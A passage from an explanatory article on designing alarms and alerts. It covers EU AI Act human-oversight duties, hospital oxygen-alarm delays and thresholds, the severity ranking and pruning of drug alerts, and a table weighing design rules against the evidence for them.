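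The duty does not apply yet. An amendment the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. AI in cars and aircraft mainly falls under separate laws for those industries.

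The available evidence suggests that making operators aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. In Skitka's study, students who learned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to announce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness duty is hard to enforce. The other duties in Article 14 may matter more, since an operator who knows a system's limits can check where it is weakest.

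When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other features, Article 14 normally requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found that a second crew member made no difference, but her co-pilots did not have to make a separate check, so her finding is weak evidence against this rule.

### Waiting before the alarm sounds

Many low-oxygen alarms in hospitals end before a nurse can reach the bed. A monitor can avoid these by sounding only if the reading stays low for a set time. The delay works partly like a higher threshold, because the monitor requires more evidence before it alerts. It can also improve sensitivity, since a reading that stays low is more likely to reflect a real problem than a brief dip from movement or a loose sensor. However, the delay also means the alarm sounds later for patients in real trouble.

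A Stanford children's hospital used longer alarm delays for milder drops in oxygen saturation. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings for patients whose saturation is normally above 90%.

| Oxygen saturation | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|
| 80–89% | 60 seconds |
| 70–79% | 30 seconds |
| 60–69% | 15 seconds |
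| Below 60% | None |

*Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that average alarms per patient per day fell from 25.7 to 8.7 on a heart ward and from 19.1 to 6.2 in intensive care, and that the reduction lasted at least two years. Nurses felt better able to respond to alarms, but families did not report better sleep.

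Besides adding the delays, the hospital relaxed the limits for breathing rate and extra heartbeats, and oxygen alarms account for only about 60% of the reduction. The first comparison was between summer 2019 and autumn 2020, so the pandemic may also have changed the mix of patients.

The researchers checked for harm and found no increase in calls to the rapid response team, emergency transfers or resuscitations. If these events were rare, though, the study could have missed an increase. The two units had about 2,000 patient-days every four weeks, or 26,000 a year. If there were one resuscitation per 1,000 patient-days, a rise from 26 a year to 35 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also surveyed nurses about their ability to respond, but a survey doesn't measure how fast nurses reached patients after an alarm.

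Other hospitals have changed the oxygen level that triggers an alarm. At the University of California, San Francisco, monitors averaged 58 low-oxygen alarms per patient per day. A nurse with five such patients would get about 12 an hour, the industrial maximum, from one type of sensor. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the beeps*, lowering the limit from 92% to 88% reduced alarms by 70% and delayed detection by 11 seconds. That delay applies only to patients whose oxygen falls below 88%. A patient who stays at 89% for hours no longer sets off the alarm, which is safe only if doctors are right that 89% is harmless for that patient. The hospital tracked harm and escalations of care while it tested the new limit on two units.

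Lowering the alarm limit could also remove many alarms at other hospitals. *Reducing the Frequency of Pulse Oximetry Alarms at a Children's Hospital* (2023) describes a project that began with 1.12 million oxygen alarms, 41% of them for readings of 88% or above. Patient Safety Solutions reports that a longer alarm delay and better heart-monitor leads together cut alarms per bed by 28.5% at Texas Children's Hospital. Philips (2026), which makes patient monitors, summarises a study in which several changes together cut alarm notifications at a children's unit from 71 to 22 per bed per day over three and a half years, with no increase in safety events.

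In all of these projects, hospitals compared alarms before and after a change, usually while changing several things at once. The results are convincing about the number of alarms, because a fall of two-thirds is far larger than ordinary variation, but much less convincing about rare harms.

A newborn unit at the Mayo Clinic set out to halve the number of brief oxygen alarms from 14 per baby per hour, partly through new limits and delays (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021, *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*). To check safety, the unit monitored how much time babies spent in the target oxygen range. This measure is more sensitive than the number of resuscitations because every baby contributes to it all day, so it can reveal a small change for the worse much sooner.

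Hospitals can also test alarm settings on recorded data before any patient depends on them. For *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* (Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully, 2016), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration applied four oxygen limits and delays of 10 to 60 seconds to recorded readings from intensive care patients to see how alarm rates changed. Hospitals could use the same method to find out how many serious drops in oxygen each setting would miss and how late the alarm would sound for the rest.

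### Ranking drug alerts by severity

Marilyn Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two Boston hospitals whose software used the same information about drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones. The other showed every alert the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of the interruptive alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe interactions, the figures were 100% and 34%.

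The 100% figure is weak evidence of doctors' attention, because the software blocked them from ordering both drugs in the most severe cases. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers measured whether doctors accepted alerts, not whether patients came to harm. Nobody counted hazards among the interactions that the first hospital had ranked too low for an interruptive alert.

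A randomised trial shows that an alert that forces a response can change behaviour a great deal and still be too risky to use. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that almost completely blocked doctors from prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the comparison group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs. The researchers counted the harm from obeying an alert, which studies of override rates leave out.

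### Removing alerts that people always dismiss

Hospitals can search their records for alerts that staff nearly always dismiss. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, Siru Liu and colleagues (2024) trained software on almost 3 million past alerts to predict which ones staff would accept. They used the patterns it learned to suggest new conditions for showing an alert. One pattern might be, for example, that staff in one department always dismiss a reminder meant for another. Reviewers judged 96 of the suggestions helpful, and together these would have removed 9.3% of the alerts.

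Vanderbilt had already made larger cuts through Clickbusters, a programme that asked its clinicians to review alerts. Allison McCoy and colleagues (2022) report that the clinicians examined 84 alerts in detail and reduced the weekly total by about 70,000, or 15%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the software's suggestions came from old records, while the clinicians' changes went into use.

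Neither project measured missed hazards. Liu and colleagues could count the alerts that would have disappeared, but could not determine what would have happened to patients without them. Clinicians sometimes dismiss alerts they should follow. Reviewers examined a sample of overrides by the primary care providers who overrode drug-interaction alerts most often, and considered about a third inappropriate. Software that learned from those providers might have recommended removing some useful alerts.

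Vanderbilt's approach reduces this risk by having people review each suggestion before anything changes. A hospital could also keep the removed alerts running silently for a few months and have a pharmacist check a sample. If patients for whom an alert would have appeared do no worse than before, the hospital can retire that alert with more confidence.

### The main rules and their support

In the table, "trials" means randomised trials. Laboratory work covers experiments with simulated tasks, which mostly involved students.

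| Rule | What supports it | Where it conflicts with other aims |
|---|---|---|
| Send fewer alerts | Before-and-after projects in hospitals, which had little power to detect rare harms | May hide true hazards |
| Set the threshold for person and system together | Theory and laboratory work | The detector alone misses more, and its maker may be liable |
| Require an action for every alert | Expert judgement | Rules out weak warnings that are useful only as background |
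| Reserve interruption for urgent cases | Expert judgement and a comparison of two hospitals; trials of both passive and interruptive alerts reported fewer deaths | Staff may not see a passive alert in time |
| Show confidence | Laboratory work, with mixed results | People with other work tend to ignore the weaker warnings, including true ones |
| Keep raw data visible | Laboratory work, and indirect evidence from air traffic control | Checking takes time from other tasks |
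| Train with failures | Laboratory work in small, short experiments | May increase distrust of a good system that people already underuse |
| Track PPV and misses after launch | Expert judgement, and outside tests that exposed a weak sepsis model | Successful treatment can make true alerts look false |

A rule can be right without trials to support it. For example, nobody needs a randomised trial to justify removing an alarm from a disconnected pump. Trials are most valuable where a rule trades one harm for another, as it does whenever a designer raises a threshold or makes an interruptive alert passive.

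### What to do when two rules conflict

The coloured icons in the CONCERN trial did not tell staff to do anything in particular, so they seem to break the rule that every alert needs a response. The conflict mostly disappears if the rule covers only signals that interrupt people, because a passive risk score can then count as information instead of an alarm. Designers then have to make sure nobody relies on the passive display as the only protection against an urgent hazard.

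Colour conventions are harder to reconcile. In a cockpit, amber means that the crew can respond later. In Wiczorek and Manzey's simulated chemical plant, it meant that a fault was possible but not certain. A weak sign of an engine fire is both uncertain and urgent, and one colour can't show both. Using colour for urgency and a number or words for confidence would avoid this problem, but would give a busy operator more to read.

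Delaying alerts conflicts with the advice to warn people early. The right delay depends on how fast the hazard develops and how often it goes away by itself. Waiting 30 seconds makes sense for a mild drop in oxygen, since half of UCSF's alarms ended within that time, but it makes no sense for a car closing on a stopped lorry.

For training, Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors*, which gives guidance for offshore oil and gas, recommends practising with rare alarms. This teaches operators to respond when the system works, but they also need practice with failures to learn to check for hazards when there is no alert. Operators who see only failures may come to distrust a good system, so a sensible exercise would mix missed hazards with true alerts and tell operators afterwards how often each occurs in real use.

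Tracking misses is difficult because a missed hazard leaves no alert to review. Searching through cases without alerts is impractical when hazards are rare, but an organisation can often work backwards from hazards it discovers in other ways. A hospital can list every patient who had a cardiac arrest and check whether the system flagged them in time to help. If the system flagged 40 of 50, its hit rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. This method works less well in security, where some attacks are never discovered, and it overestimates the hit rate if people discover hazards mainly because the system flagged them.
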